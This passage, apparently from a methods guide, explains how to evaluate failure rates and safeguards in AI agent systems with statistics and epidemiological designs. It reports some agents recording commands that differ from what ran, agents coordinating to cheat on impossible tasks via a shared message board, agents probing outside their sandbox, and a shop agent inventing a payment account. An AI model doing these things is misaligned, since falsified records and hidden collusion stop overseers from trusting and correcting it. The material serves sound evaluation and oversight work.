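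Process tracing depends on an accurate record, and agents can sometimes alter theirs. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls whose recorded command was not the one that ran. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, but they could not rule out larger ones, which would have been harder to spot. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as less reliable than human researchers. An operator who expects to trace failures should keep at least one log that the agents cannot write to.

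Comparing independent records also helps. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) covers eight database failures that an agent had to diagnose and fix over ten days at a large technology company. The author, who worked there and directed the agent, compared session transcripts, code change history, and deployment and workload records, and treated agreement between them as the evidence. The paper attributes the agent's difficulties more to missing access than to poor reasoning. Agreement between the records can make it nearly certain that the agent lacked a particular permission when it got stuck, but it cannot show that the agent would have fixed the database with that permission. The author acknowledges having no way to vary either the agent's access or its reasoning.

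### What a clean record is worth

If the operator knows how many tasks the agents did, the record also gives a failure rate. The software team with the shared file store logged nine failures in 600 tasks, or 1.5%. This figure is exact for that week if the log is complete, but it is an uncertain estimate of how the same system would perform if the week's work were repeated many times. If the tasks were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.7% to 2.8%.

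Operators often have no failures of a given kind to count, especially for the most serious ones. The observed rate is then zero, but nobody should conclude that the true rate is zero. If each task fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives a clean record at least 5% of the time solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

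If a system completes 500 independent tasks without a failure, the "rule of three" gives an upper 95% confidence limit of 3/500, or 0.6%, for its failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the system would complete all 500 tasks without a failure less than 5% of the time. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, brought the rule to the attention of surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no complications. Eypasch and colleagues calculated upper limits on the risk of losing a limb or dying from an injury to a major blood vessel, using published series in which neither had happened. The limits ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

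By the same rule, ruling out a rarer failure takes more clean trials. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, states that putting the limit below 10% takes 29 clean trials, below 1% takes 299, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. An operator who wants to rule out a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks would need about 300,000 clean tasks.

The upper limit is a poor best guess of the failure rate. Suppose one tool has failed in 4 of 1,000 tasks and a newer one in none of 500. Comparing the older tool's failure rate of 0.4% with the newer tool's upper limit of 0.6% would favour the older tool, although the newer one has the better record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious figures can backfire in later calculations, and recommends combining the data with an explicit statement of prior knowledge.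 That statement matters a great deal when there are no failures. For 500 tasks without a failure, the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior, two standard ways of expressing complete ignorance, give average estimates of 0.2% and 0.1%.

The limit of 0.6% depends on conditions that agent systems often violate:

| What lies behind the 500 clean tasks | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|
| Independent tasks under constant conditions, every failure detected | 0.6% |
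| The operator detects only half of all failures | 1.2% |
| A new model replaced the old one after task 300 | 1.5% for the new model |
| 50 sessions of ten tasks, in which all tasks of a session succeed or fail together | 6% |
| An attacker who waits until the test is over | No limit for the time after the test |

#### Dependence between tasks

Tasks that share memory, files or messages can fail together. In the extreme case in the table, the 500 tasks amount to only 50 independent observations, and real systems lie somewhere between that and full independence. During the attack on Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the message board, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Their choices were not independent. Had OpenAI tested 533 isolated agents and seen no attack, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of 0.6% for isolated agents, but we could infer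 very little from that about agents that can read each other's messages.

Shared causes matter even more when harm takes several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two steps, each of which has a 10% chance of success when tested on its own. If the steps are independent, an agent that tries each once has a 1% chance of completing both. If success at both depends on the same hidden factor, such as whether a note in memory describes the method, the agent completes either both steps or neither, and its chance of completing both is 10%. Testing the steps separately would show the same 10% success rate for each step in either case.

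How much a clean record proves also depends on what an agent keeps after a failed attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a dangerous task with four steps, where an agent has failed at each step ten times in testing. They calculate how many more attempts can be made while keeping the chance of completing the whole task at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The limit is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps the steps it has completed. A shared message board preserves progress for a whole group of agents. In the Hugging Face incident, a reset could wipe an agent's recent memory, but the messages it had posted stayed available to it and the others.

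#### Changing conditions

A clean record applies only to the system that produced it and the work it was doing at the time. Five hundred bookkeeping tasks completed without incident reveal little about how the same agents would behave when browsing the web, and some or all of the evidence stops applying when the operator changes the model or the prompts. Srivastava proposes labelling each piece of evidence with an expiry date, the exact configuration it came from and the components it depends on. A change to one tool would then invalidate only the tests that relied on that tool. Srivastava notes that nobody has yet validated the framework in practice, but it addresses a real problem with long records. Operators tend to add up clean months from what were in effect several different systems.

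#### Adversaries who adapt

The rule of three treats failures as accidents with a stable probability. An attacker can wait. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, analyses an attacker with access to an agent's inputs who does nothing until the system has passed its assessment. If the operator then stops inspecting, the expected number of additional failures is at least

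H × (v − p) × (1 − γ).

Here H is the number of tasks after the assessment, v is the failure rate under attack, p is the ordinary failure rate, and 1 − γ is the minimum probability that a system not under attack passes. With 1,000 tasks, a failure rate of 20% under attack and 0.1% otherwise, and a 95% chance of passing, the result is about 189 additional failures. A stricter test does not lower this number if it still passes 95% of systems not under attack.

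Singh also tested a simulated banking agent, which had violated no security goal in 20 earlier trials without an attack. An attacker that became active only after the assessment added about two violations per four tasks (95% interval 1.67 to 2.29). A monitor that kept checking the agent after the assessment and could withdraw approval reduced violations from 12 to 3.8 per 24 assigned tasks, although the agent also carried out fewer tasks.

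### From one case to others

Robert Yin's *Case Study Research*, a standard textbook on the method, distinguishes two ways to generalise beyond the cases studied. Statistical generalisation goes from a sample to the population it came from, and one system is far too small a sample. Analytic generalisation goes from a case to a theory, which then applies wherever its conditions hold. In the same way, an experiment in one physics laboratory can count for or against a law of nature.

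For example, one agent renamed a function while another was writing a program that called it. One theory is that such collisions occur when an agent spends seconds or minutes writing something based on a file that others can change in the meantime. If so, similar failures should occur in any system with these features, and far fewer should occur where an agent must lock a file before reading it. An evaluator can test the theory on a second system that uses locks. If collisions are just as common there, the theory is wrong or incomplete.

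Bent Flyvbjerg argued in a 2006 article on misunderstandings about case studies that a carefully chosen case can provide stronger evidence than a typical one. In his example, a clinic wanted to know whether workers who handled organic solvents suffered brain damage, so it looked for a workplace that followed all the safety rules. If the damage occurred even there, it was likely to occur in less careful workplaces too. Flyvbjerg calls this a critical case.

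The Hugging Face incident is a critical case for coordination because the agents coordinated even though OpenAI had intended to isolate them. Coordination should be at least as feasible in systems that deliberately give agents a shared channel. But bad behaviour was to be expected in this incident, since OpenAI itself called the main model highly persistent, the task was hacking, and some tasks had no legitimate solution. Bad behaviour under those conditions is weak evidence about agents that answer customer emails. *Agents of Chaos* has a similar limitation, since its agents had very broad permissions and twenty people were working against them.

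Critics often object that researchers choose cases because they are striking. *When Errors Become Narratives*, for example, includes only incidents that raised no usable alarm, so it cannot show how often the system's alarms work. Selection also makes causes harder to identify. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks, but they picked most of their transcripts by searching for use of the message board. Those transcripts cannot show how much an impossible task increased an agent's chance of joining them. Measuring that effect would also require transcripts of agents that had impossible tasks but never used the board.

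How much this matters depends on the claim. For a claim about what is possible, looking where failures are likely is efficient. For a claim about mechanism, most of the support comes from the sequence of events within the case, and Flyvbjerg adds that extreme cases often reveal more than average ones because they involve more people and mechanisms. Neither justification applies to claims about how often failures occur or which features make them more likely. An operator can partly correct the problem by also tracing successful runs, for instance by matching each failure with a successful run of the same kind of task on the same day. Epidemiologists call this design a case-control study. If 80% of the failed runs followed a handover between agents, but so did 80% of the successful ones, the handover probably did not cause the failures.

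### Following many agents over time

Another remedy is to start with a defined group of agents and record everything they do, whether or not it ends badly. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) takes this design from medicine, where it is called a cohort study. Researchers who studied smoking could not tell people to smoke, so they followed large groups, recorded who smoked, and compared how many smokers and non-smokers later became ill.

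Jiang and Colditz followed 200 agents, built on nine models, through the same 18 data-analysis tasks in a simulated working environment. Each agent carried a notebook from one task to the next. Before each task, the agent learned which files in its folder it needed. They recorded "curiosity" when an agent opened another file in the folder, and "probing" when it went further, for example by looking outside the folder, inspecting the machine or trying something that the environment blocked. They did not tell agents to be curious, because opening other files would then have shown only that the agents followed instructions.

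Curiosity occurred in 834 of the 3,600 tasks (23%) and probing in 641 (18%). Agents that had been curious earlier in a task had 1.96 times the odds of later probing as agents that had never been curious, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.08 to 3.55. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If the probability of probing were 10% without curiosity, it would be about 18% after curiosity, with an interval from 11% to 28%, so the data are compatible with either a negligible or a large difference.

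The interval is this wide, despite 3,600 tasks, partly because the same agents probed repeatedly. All 641 cases came from 72 agents. If probing had been spread randomly across tasks, only about six of the 200 agents would have completed their 18 tasks without it, but 128 did. Jiang and Colditz allowed for this by treating the agent, not the task, as the independent unit. Agents in a multi-agent system also influence each other, so the independent unit would often be a whole instance of the system.

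Unlike a collection of incidents, a cohort has a denominator, so researchers can calculate rates for the group under study. It also includes agents that did not show the behaviour, which allows comparison. Because the logs are in order, Jiang and Colditz could count curiosity only when it came before the first probing in the same task. Following agents over many tasks also shows trends. Curiosity fell from 32% of the first six tasks to 19% of the remaining twelve, while probing stayed at 17% to 19% throughout.

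The odds ratio is still an association. Jiang and Colditz adjusted it for the model, the task and how far the agent had got into the task, so these factors should not explain the difference. But agents with the same model can differ in other ways. In an earlier task, an agent may have written a note that recommends exploring the system, and that note could lead to both curiosity and probing. An agent that is stuck may also search more widely, first inside its folder and then outside it. In either case, curiosity would predict probing without causing it, so preventing curiosity would not reduce probing. Jiang and Colditz acknowledge that they cannot rule out such unmeasured factors.

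The same issue arises in a second cohort of 106 agents working through 20 tasks each. Agents that had checked the data more often in earlier tasks were less likely to give a wrong or missing answer in the next one (odds ratio 0.82 per standard deviation of checking, 95% interval 0.67 to 0.98). Making agents check more might improve their answers, or checking might be a sign of runs that were going well anyway. When two agents with the same model worked on the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs, so adjusting for model and task leaves considerable variation unexplained.

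Jiang and Colditz estimate that, if the association is causal, preventing curiosity might avoid about a quarter of the probing (95% interval 5% to 38%). They suggest limiting which files an agent can open. Even if the association is causal, their estimate does not measure the effect of that limit. It assumes that removing curiosity leaves everything else unchanged, but an agent that cannot open a file in its own folder may look for a copy elsewhere. Their definition of probing also includes attempts at something the environment blocks, so the limit could increase the number of recorded cases.

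## Comparing outcomes before and after a safeguard

Jiang and Colditz estimated how much a limit on file access might reduce probing, but they did not introduce one. An operator who does introduce a safeguard can compare the failures recorded before and after it. As *How to study improvement interventions* points out, this comparison assumes that any difference between the two periods is due to the intervention. That assumption has often failed in medicine. *The quality of the evidence base for clinical pathway effectiveness*, a review of standardised plans for hospital care, concludes that simple before-and-after studies tend to overestimate effects. An operator with a single live system may have no better method at first, so the comparison is worth doing carefully.

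### Planning and calculating the comparison

The operator should write down the outcome, the start date and the length of the follow-up before switching the safeguard on. An operator who instead tests five unrelated outcomes afterwards has a 23% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level, even if the safeguard does nothing. For the software team that added a check on out-of-date writes, the outcome could be the number of tasks in which one agent overwrote another's work, counted over whole weeks so that both periods contain the same weekdays. The team can leave out tasks that are in progress when the check starts, but it should count every later task, including those in which the check never rejected anything.

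Suppose there are a failures in T₀ tasks before the safeguard and b failures in T₁ tasks after it. The rate ratio and its 95% confidence interval are

RR = (b/T₁) / (a/T₀), with interval RR × exp(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)).

The team had nine failures in 600 tasks and then three in 300. Its rate ratio is 0.67, with an interval from 0.18 to 2.5. The data are therefore compatible with a check that prevents four-fifths of failures and with one that more than doubles them. The rate difference is

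b/T₁ − a/T₀ ± 1.96 × √(a/T₀² + b/T₁²),

which gives 0.5 fewer failures per hundred tasks, with an interval from 2 fewer to 1 more. Both formulas assume that failures are independent, and both are rough when a count is as small as three.

The width of the ratio's interval depends on the number of failures, so tasks without failures do little to narrow it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a safeguard that halves the failure rate, an operator needs about 49 failures before it and 25 after it, over the same number of tasks. At the team's original rate of 1.5 failures per hundred tasks, that means about 3,300 tasks in each period, or more than five weeks per period at 600 tasks a week.

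The operator should also record any false alarms, delays and blocked legitimate work that the safeguard causes. The guard script in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository searched the text of each command for forbidden patterns. It blocked a harmless edit because the message describing the edit quoted a forbidden command, and the same false alarm occurred again weeks later. The script also let some dangerous commands through, because its pattern for a destructive Git reset did not match if certain options came first. A count of blocked commands would have included the false alarms as successes and left out the dangerous commands that the script missed.

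Human approval steps can take up a lot of users' time and attention, which nobody logs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among users of its coding agent, who stop paying close attention when they have to approve many commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests, so nearly every request delays the work without stopping anything. Auto mode does not ask for approval at every step, and among business customers, the people who use it submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). However, that difference doesn't measure how much approval steps slow people down, because the people who chose auto mode may have been more productive already.

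The rate difference is more useful for weighing the time a check saves against the time it takes up. If the team's check prevents 0.5 failures per hundred tasks and each failure takes an hour to repair, it saves 30 minutes per hundred tasks. If it also rejects 20 harmless writes per hundred tasks and each retry takes two minutes, it adds 40 minutes of work. The check would then be worth keeping only if some of the failures did more serious damage.

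### An eight-day study of one safeguard

Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, evaluated a safeguard called Governor in DunCrew, an agent system that runs on the user's computer. Deng's method does not cover coordination between agents, but the before-and-after comparison raises the same problems as it would in a multi-agent system. A classifier labels each of the agent's steps as exploring, executing, planning or verifying, and Governor applies seven rules to the sequence of labels. For example, if the agent explores twelve times in a row, Governor adds a warning to the model's next prompt and advises a different approach, but the agent can ignore the warning.

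| | Before Governor, 27–30 March 2026 | With Governor, from 31 March to 3 April |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 101 | 246 |
| Failures | 12 | 14 |
| Success rate | 88.1% | 94.3% |
| Average tokens per task | 275,000 | 154,000 |
| Average steps per task | 22.2 | 14.0 |

The success rate rose by 6.2 percentage points. Deng gives no confidence interval, but the table contains enough information to calculate one. The standard error of a difference between two proportions is

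√(0.881 × 0.119 / 101 + 0.943 × 0.057 / 246) ≈ 0.035,

so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to +13 points. Governor could have made a large difference or none. Expressed as a ratio, the failure rate fell by about half (0.48, interval 0.23 to 1.00).

Governor adjusts a rule only if a chi-square test, corrected for small samples, gives a value of at least 3.84. The same test gives about 3.1 for Deng's main result (12 failures in 101 tasks versus 14 in 246), so that result would not meet Governor's standard for changing one of its own thresholds. A study would need about 325 tasks in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of this size.

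These calculations treat the tasks as independent, which understates the uncertainty, because someone who gives an agent a difficult job often follows it with several related ones. If the tasks came in pairs that always succeeded or failed together, the interval would widen to between −4 and +16 points.

Deng ruled out one important alternative explanation by freezing the system prompt. The version history shows that the prompt last changed on 24 March, three days before data collection began, and nobody changed the tool definitions or skill templates during the eight days of collection. All tasks used the same named model, Qwen-3.6-plus-preview.

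Deng revised Governor itself, raising the limit on consecutive exploration steps from eight to twelve, lowering another threshold because its rule almost never fired, and disabling a rule against long tasks. Deng presents these revisions as evidence that the system corrects itself, but they make the result harder to interpret. The paper does not date them, so readers cannot tell which version of Governor was running in which tasks. Testing the final version properly would require new tasks that were not used to set the thresholds.

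The rules came from 92 traces recorded before deployment. If some of those traces are also among the 101 tasks in the "before" period, Deng designed Governor around that period's failures. There were only 12 failures in those four days, so some of the patterns in them would be due to chance and would become rarer afterwards even without Governor.

The step counts are also inconsistent. Deng's summary of the data gives 3,015 steps for all 347 tasks, an average of 8.7. But Deng also reports a 37% fall in task length, from an average of 22.2 steps for the first 101 tasks to 14.0 for the other 246, which would make the overall average 16.4. The two sets of figures can't be counts of the same thing, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. It also doesn't define what counts as a successful task, which matters even more for the main result.

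### Why tasks where a rule fired are the wrong comparison

Deng divided the 246 later tasks by whether any of Governor's rules had fired. The success rate was 96.4% in the 193 tasks where a rule fired and 86.8% in the 53 where none did. Deng lists this difference among the key findings, and it looks like good evidence that the warnings help.

But a safeguard with no effect could produce the same pattern. Suppose a rule adds an empty message to the prompt at step 12. Out of 100 tasks, five fail within the first few steps, 35 succeed before step 12, and 60 reach step 12, of which 58 succeed. The success rate is 97% where the rule fired (58 of 60) and 88% where it did not (35 of 40). The five early failures are all in the second group because those tasks ended before the rule could fire.

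Deng also notices this and explains that failures without a warning happened in the first few steps, before any rule's condition applied. Tasks without a warning averaged 5.6 steps, compared with 16.3 for tasks with one. The explanation is sensible, but it leaves no reason to treat the 96.4% as evidence of benefit.

Epidemiologists call this problem immortal time bias. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* defines immortal time as a period in which a person cannot experience the outcome because of the study's design. For example, *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* considers whether winning a Nobel Prize lengthens a scientist's life. If researchers measure survival from the day a discovery is published, the winners must survive until the award, while the other scientists can die at any time.

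*Randomized Trials Built on Sand* describes the same error in a study of 22,620 older patients who had left hospital after treatment for chronic lung disease. The researchers classed patients as users of an inhaled drug if they filled a prescription within 90 days. Users had a 29% lower risk of death. But patients who died in the first week had little chance to fill a prescription, so most of them counted as non-users.

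Two of Governor's rules show how misleading these success rates can be. The rule against long runs of exploration fired in 146 tasks, and 98.6% of them succeeded. The rule against long tasks fired in 43 tasks, and all of them succeeded. Deng calls the first rule the most valuable, but takes the second rule's 100% success rate as confirmation that disabling it was right. Both rules can fire only after a task has lasted a while, and tasks with more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time across the data, so neither rule's success rate is much evidence of its effect.

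The bias can also run the other way. Deng analysed 2,000 public runs of SWE-agent, another coding agent, in which failed runs averaged 30.1 steps and successful ones 16.0. An empty message at step 20 would appear more often in the failed runs and so seem to cause failures.

Deng's comparison of Governor with Reflexion, DunCrew's mechanism for reflecting on an error and trying again, has a related flaw. Deng reports a 94.3% success rate with both mechanisms and 89.6% with Reflexion alone. The first figure matches the rate for all tasks in the later period, including those without errors, while the second measures recovery from errors. Tasks that run into errors are harder on average, so the first figure would probably be higher even if Governor had no effect.

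Deng could make a fairer comparison with existing data. Governor's rules need only the sequence of steps, so Deng could apply them to the 101 earlier traces and mark where the first warning would have appeared in each task. The success rate of the marked tasks could then serve as an estimate of how often the later tasks that received warnings would have succeeded without them. This would be fairer because every task in both groups would have run long enough to trigger a warning. Only the first warning in each task should count, because it may change all the steps that follow. The two groups would still come from different days, so other differences between the periods would remain.

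### What else can change between the periods

#### The mix of tasks

DunCrew handled about 25 tasks a day before Governor and about 62 a day afterwards. The first period ran from a Friday to a Monday and the second from a Tuesday to a Friday, so only the first included a weekend. People probably didn't use the system for exactly the same kinds of work in both periods.

A change in the mix of tasks could explain the entire improvement. Suppose coding tasks fail 16% of the time and document tasks 4%, with or without Governor. If coding tasks make up two-thirds of all tasks in the first period but only a sixth in the second, the overall failure rate falls from 12% to 6%. The success rate then rises from 88% to 94%, as it did in Deng's study, even though the system is no better at either kind of task. Easier tasks would probably also take fewer steps and tokens.

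An operator can check whether a change in the mix of tasks affected the comparison by recording each task's type when it arrives and comparing failure rates within each type. To get a single figure, the operator can apply both periods' rates to the same mix, for instance half coding tasks and half document tasks. This only corrects for differences that the categories capture. If the coding tasks became easier after the safeguard was introduced, the comparison would still make the safeguard look more effective than it was.

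#### Changes to the model or its software

A safeguard often arrives at about the same time as a model upgrade, and the operator may not know what else changed. Anthropic found that three changes to Claude Code had made it worse for some users in March and April 2026. Each affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic had difficulty telling the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems.

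According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default amount of reasoning on 4 March and reversed the change on 7 April. Another change introduced a bug on 26 March, which Anthropic fixed on 10 April. Suppose a team using Claude Code had added a safeguard on 8 April and compared the week before with the week after. The team would have attributed any improvement from the reversal and the bug fix to the safeguard.

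#### The way people look for failures

A new safeguard often changes how an operator detects failures. Before it added its check, the software team noticed a collision only when somebody found a damaged file. The check logs every out-of-date write, including many that would have done no harm. If the team counts those log entries as failures, its total will rise. People may also inspect files less carefully once they trust the check, which would lower the count of damaged files.

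On 14 October, the day of the two documentation audits, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also added a reminder to agents about which documents usually needed updating after an edit. A simple comparison of weekly counts would make the reminder appear to have caused the failures that the audits found. To avoid such errors, the operator should use the old detection method in both periods and separately report anything the new safeguard finds. If a language model extracts the failures from transcripts, it should process both periods on the same days, as Takase recommends.

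#### The people using the system

Users learn what a system does badly and avoid asking for it. They also change how they supervise the system. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent work for longer without approving each step, but interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. If such users do more of the checking, failures may fall in the weeks after a safeguard is introduced even if it had no effect. Deng acknowledges that users may have adapted in this way.

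### Regression to the mean

Operators usually add a safeguard after things have gone badly, and this makes the "before" period unrepresentative. Suppose a system has an average of two incidents a week, and the weekly numbers follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant rate. The operator introduces a safeguard after the first week with five or more incidents. Such a week happens by chance about once in 19 weeks. The average number of incidents in it is

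2 × P(4 or more) / P(5 or more) = 2 × 0.143 / 0.053 ≈ 5.4.

The expected number of incidents in the following week is still two, so the operator should expect a fall of about 63% even if the safeguard does nothing. The next week also has a 95% chance of having fewer than five incidents, so the safeguard will nearly always seem to have helped.

The expected fall depends on how bad a week has to be before the operator acts:

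| Incidents that lead to a safeguard | How often such a week occurs | Average in that week | Expected fall with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 1 week in 3 | 3.7 | 46% |
| 4 or more | 1 week in 7 | 4.5 | 56% |
| 5 or more | 1 week in 19 | 5.4 | 63% |
| 6 or more | 1 week in 60 | 6.4 | 69% |

This assumes that the underlying rate stayed at two. If a model update had raised it to five, more weeks like the bad one would have followed without the safeguard, and a fall back to two would be a real improvement. One week of data before the safeguard is not enough to tell these cases apart.

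A longer baseline helps, but the choice of weeks matters. If the operator averages the bad week with the nine weeks before it, the baseline is about 2.2 incidents a week, and a useless safeguard would be expected to show a fall of only 8%. Leaving out the bad week makes the baseline too low. The nine earlier weeks all had fewer than five incidents, or the operator would have acted sooner, so they average only 1.8, and a useless safeguard would seem to increase incidents by about a tenth. The best baseline comes from the weeks between the decision to build the safeguard and the day it starts, because nobody selected those weeks for being good or bad. An operator who can safely wait should keep counting incidents during that time.

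The same thing happens when an operator selects agents instead of weeks. Suppose an operator adds extra checks to the fifth of its agents with the most failures. Some of those agents are unreliable, but others were just unlucky, and the unlucky ones will do better next month anyway. Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, gives a formula for the expected improvement in such a group when nobody intervenes:

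expected change = C × σ × (1 − ρ).

Here σ is the population standard deviation, C is how many standard deviations the selected group's average is from the overall average, and ρ is the correlation between the first and second measurements. If people's results never changed, ρ would be 1 and there would be no regression. Linden simulated medical costs with an average of $5,000 and a standard deviation of $1,350, and selected the most expensive fifth of patients, for whom C is 1.4. Without any treatment, their costs fell by an average of $945 when the correlation was 0.5 and $1,417 when it was 0.25.

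Real data can show much larger changes. Linden followed chronically ill members of a health plan for two years when no programme for their conditions was running. The most expensive fifth cost an average of $20,000 to $27,000 each in the first year, depending on their condition, and $7,000 to $10,000 in the second. The formula can underestimate these changes because it assumes a normal distribution. For 34 people with poor physical health scores who received no intervention, it predicted an improvement of 3.4 points, but the actual improvement was 8.3. Failure counts are often just as skewed, since a few agents may cause most failures.

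Linden recommends selecting people on the average of several earlier measurements, which reduces the role of luck. For agents, this means averaging failures over several weeks to decide which agents need extra checks. Buyers of safeguards also have reason to ask how a vendor chose its success stories. *Digital health tools and point solutions* describes vendors that enrol patients after an event such as a heart attack and then claim the next year's lower costs as savings. A safeguard vendor whose customers have all just had a serious incident could report equally impressive results.

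### Several changes at once

An experiment at Anthropic shows what happens when an operator improves many things at once. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which an agent nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. The shop lost money. Claudius let staff talk it into discounts, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time asked customers to send money to an account it had made up.

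The shop did much better in the second phase. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on that phase, states that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. By then, nearly everything about the shop was different:

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later Sonnet 4.5 |
| Agents | A shopkeeper | A shopkeeper, a "CEO" and a maker of custom merchandise |
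| Tools | Web search, email, notes and price setting | Also customer records, purchase costs in the inventory, a web browser, payment links and reminders |
| Procedure for new requests | Often quoted a price without research | Instructions to check price and delivery time first |
| Locations | One shop in San Francisco | Two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London |
| Customers | Immediately tried to make the agent misbehave | Had begun to tire of pressing for discounts |

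The comparison supports the claim that the second setup performed better in its circumstances than the first did in its own, but it cannot show how much any one change contributed. Even if we count only the model, agents, tools, procedures and locations, and treat each as a single change, there are 32 possible combinations of old and new, and the two phases cover only two of them. Anthropic also kept changing the setup throughout, so the phases were not sharply separated.

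The CEO agent, Seymour Cash, is the closest thing in the experiment to a safeguard. Anthropic wanted it to stop Claudius from giving away discounts and free items. After its introduction, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these gave up the whole price of an item. If Anthropic had chosen discounts and free items as its outcomes in advance and measured nothing else, the CEO would have looked like a success. The CEO denied more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers, but approved about eight times as many.

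A change in one kind of loss can therefore hide a bigger change in another. Suppose the shop used to give 100 discounts of $2 and ten refunds of $12. Cutting discounts by 80% saves $160, but tripling refunds costs an extra $240, so the shop is $80 worse off. Total revenue forgone would have been a better measure than the number of discounts.

Anthropic suggests that the shop may have started making money despite the CEO. The profit figures alone cannot show whether this is true, because the shop also had better models, tools and instructions while the CEO was in place. The CEO's recorded decisions are stronger evidence, since they show that it approved most of the requests it was meant to restrain. Anthropic suggests this was because the CEO and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same weaknesses.

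Anthropic considers the new procedures among the most effective changes. Making Claudius research each request led to higher prices and longer delivery estimates, which were more realistic. This is a plausible way for the procedures to have raised profit, and logs of individual sales could support it, but we cannot infer from it how much of the extra profit came from the procedures. The procedures also depended on the new research tools, so the effects of the two do not simply add up. An instruction to check prices may achieve little without a tool for doing so.

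An operator who needs to know which change worked can introduce the changes one at a time, with enough tasks between them to measure each effect. A single comparison can take more than ten weeks, as in the team's example. If the operator cannot wait that long, it is better to treat the package as one safeguard and make no claims about its parts. Anthropic also let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the setups from both phases. Having the same people test both at least removes the difference between new customers and bored ones.

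### Did the failure come back?

Many operators judge a fix by whether the failure happened again. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded this for each of the 118 failures in the ledger. A failure counted as recurring if another of the same kind occurred after the fix, and as not recurring if at least seven days passed without one. The other 71 were unknown, 53 because the study ended less than seven days after the fix and 18 because the records held no evidence either way.

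| Kind of failure | Recurred | Did not recur | Unknown | Possible recurrence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale documentation | 13 | 0 | 35 | 27% to 100% |
| Wrong fact stated by an agent | 10 | 1 | 9 | 50% to 95% |
| Runtime or provider failure | 4 | 1 | 9 | 29% to 93% |
| Secret or privacy risk | 1 | 2 | 1 | 25% to 50% |
| All failures | 39 | 8 | 71 | 33% to 93% |

The lower limit assumes that none of the unknown failures recurred, and the upper limit assumes that all of them did. For all failures, the range is 39 of 118 to 110 of 118, which is too wide to be of much use.

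Under the seven-day rule, leaving out only the unknown cases gives a misleading recurrence rate of 83% (39 of 47 failures). A failure that comes back the day after its fix is known to have recurred, while one that stays away for six days until the study ends is unknown. Fixes made in the last seven days of the study are therefore counted only if they failed. To treat both outcomes equally, the evaluator can leave out all of these fixes and, for earlier ones, count recurrences within seven days of the fix.

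Survival analysis, a set of methods from medicine, makes better use of the data when follow-up times differ. Suppose a study follows ten fixes. Two fail in the first week, and follow-up ends for another three at the end of that week. One of the remaining five fails in the second week. The estimated chance that a fix lasts two weeks is 8/10 × 4/5, or 64%, so the estimated two-week recurrence rate is 36%. The three fixes with short follow-up count in the first week's estimate but not the second's. This works if their follow-up ended for reasons unrelated to how likely they were to fail.

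The result also depends heavily on how broadly an evaluator defines "the same kind" of failure. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check on 24 September for files that need to change together. Outdated counts of skills and scripts then appeared, and new checks on 3 October dealt with those. References to renamed scripts appeared next, and Hassanzadeh Aliabadi fixed them on 9 October. Each check stopped the pattern it was written for, but the documentation kept going stale in other ways. An evaluator can count only the targeted pattern when judging whether a check works as designed, but needs to count all stale documentation when judging whether agents can now rely on it.

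The 118 fixes also include 57 in which the author corrected the affected document or record without adding a rule or check. There is no reason to expect these to prevent a similar failure elsewhere. The other 61 were written rules (23) or code or configuration (38), and an evaluation of safeguards should report recurrence for them separately.

Judging whether a failure recurred also takes some effort. Two language model coders reviewed the same random sample of 30 failures and agreed on 22. For the other eight, one coder found concrete evidence about recurrence while the other answered "unknown". A more thorough search of the logs would probably have reduced the number of unknown cases.

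Even when a fix is fully recorded, outcomes before and after it need to be compared, because a rare failure might not have recurred within a week anyway. Without a fix, a failure that happens once a month on average has a 79% chance of not occurring in a given week, compared with 14% for one that happens twice a week. Before treating a week without the failure as a success, an operator should work out how often it used to occur and whether the agents have since done the kind of work that caused it.

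## Ruling out other explanations for a change over time

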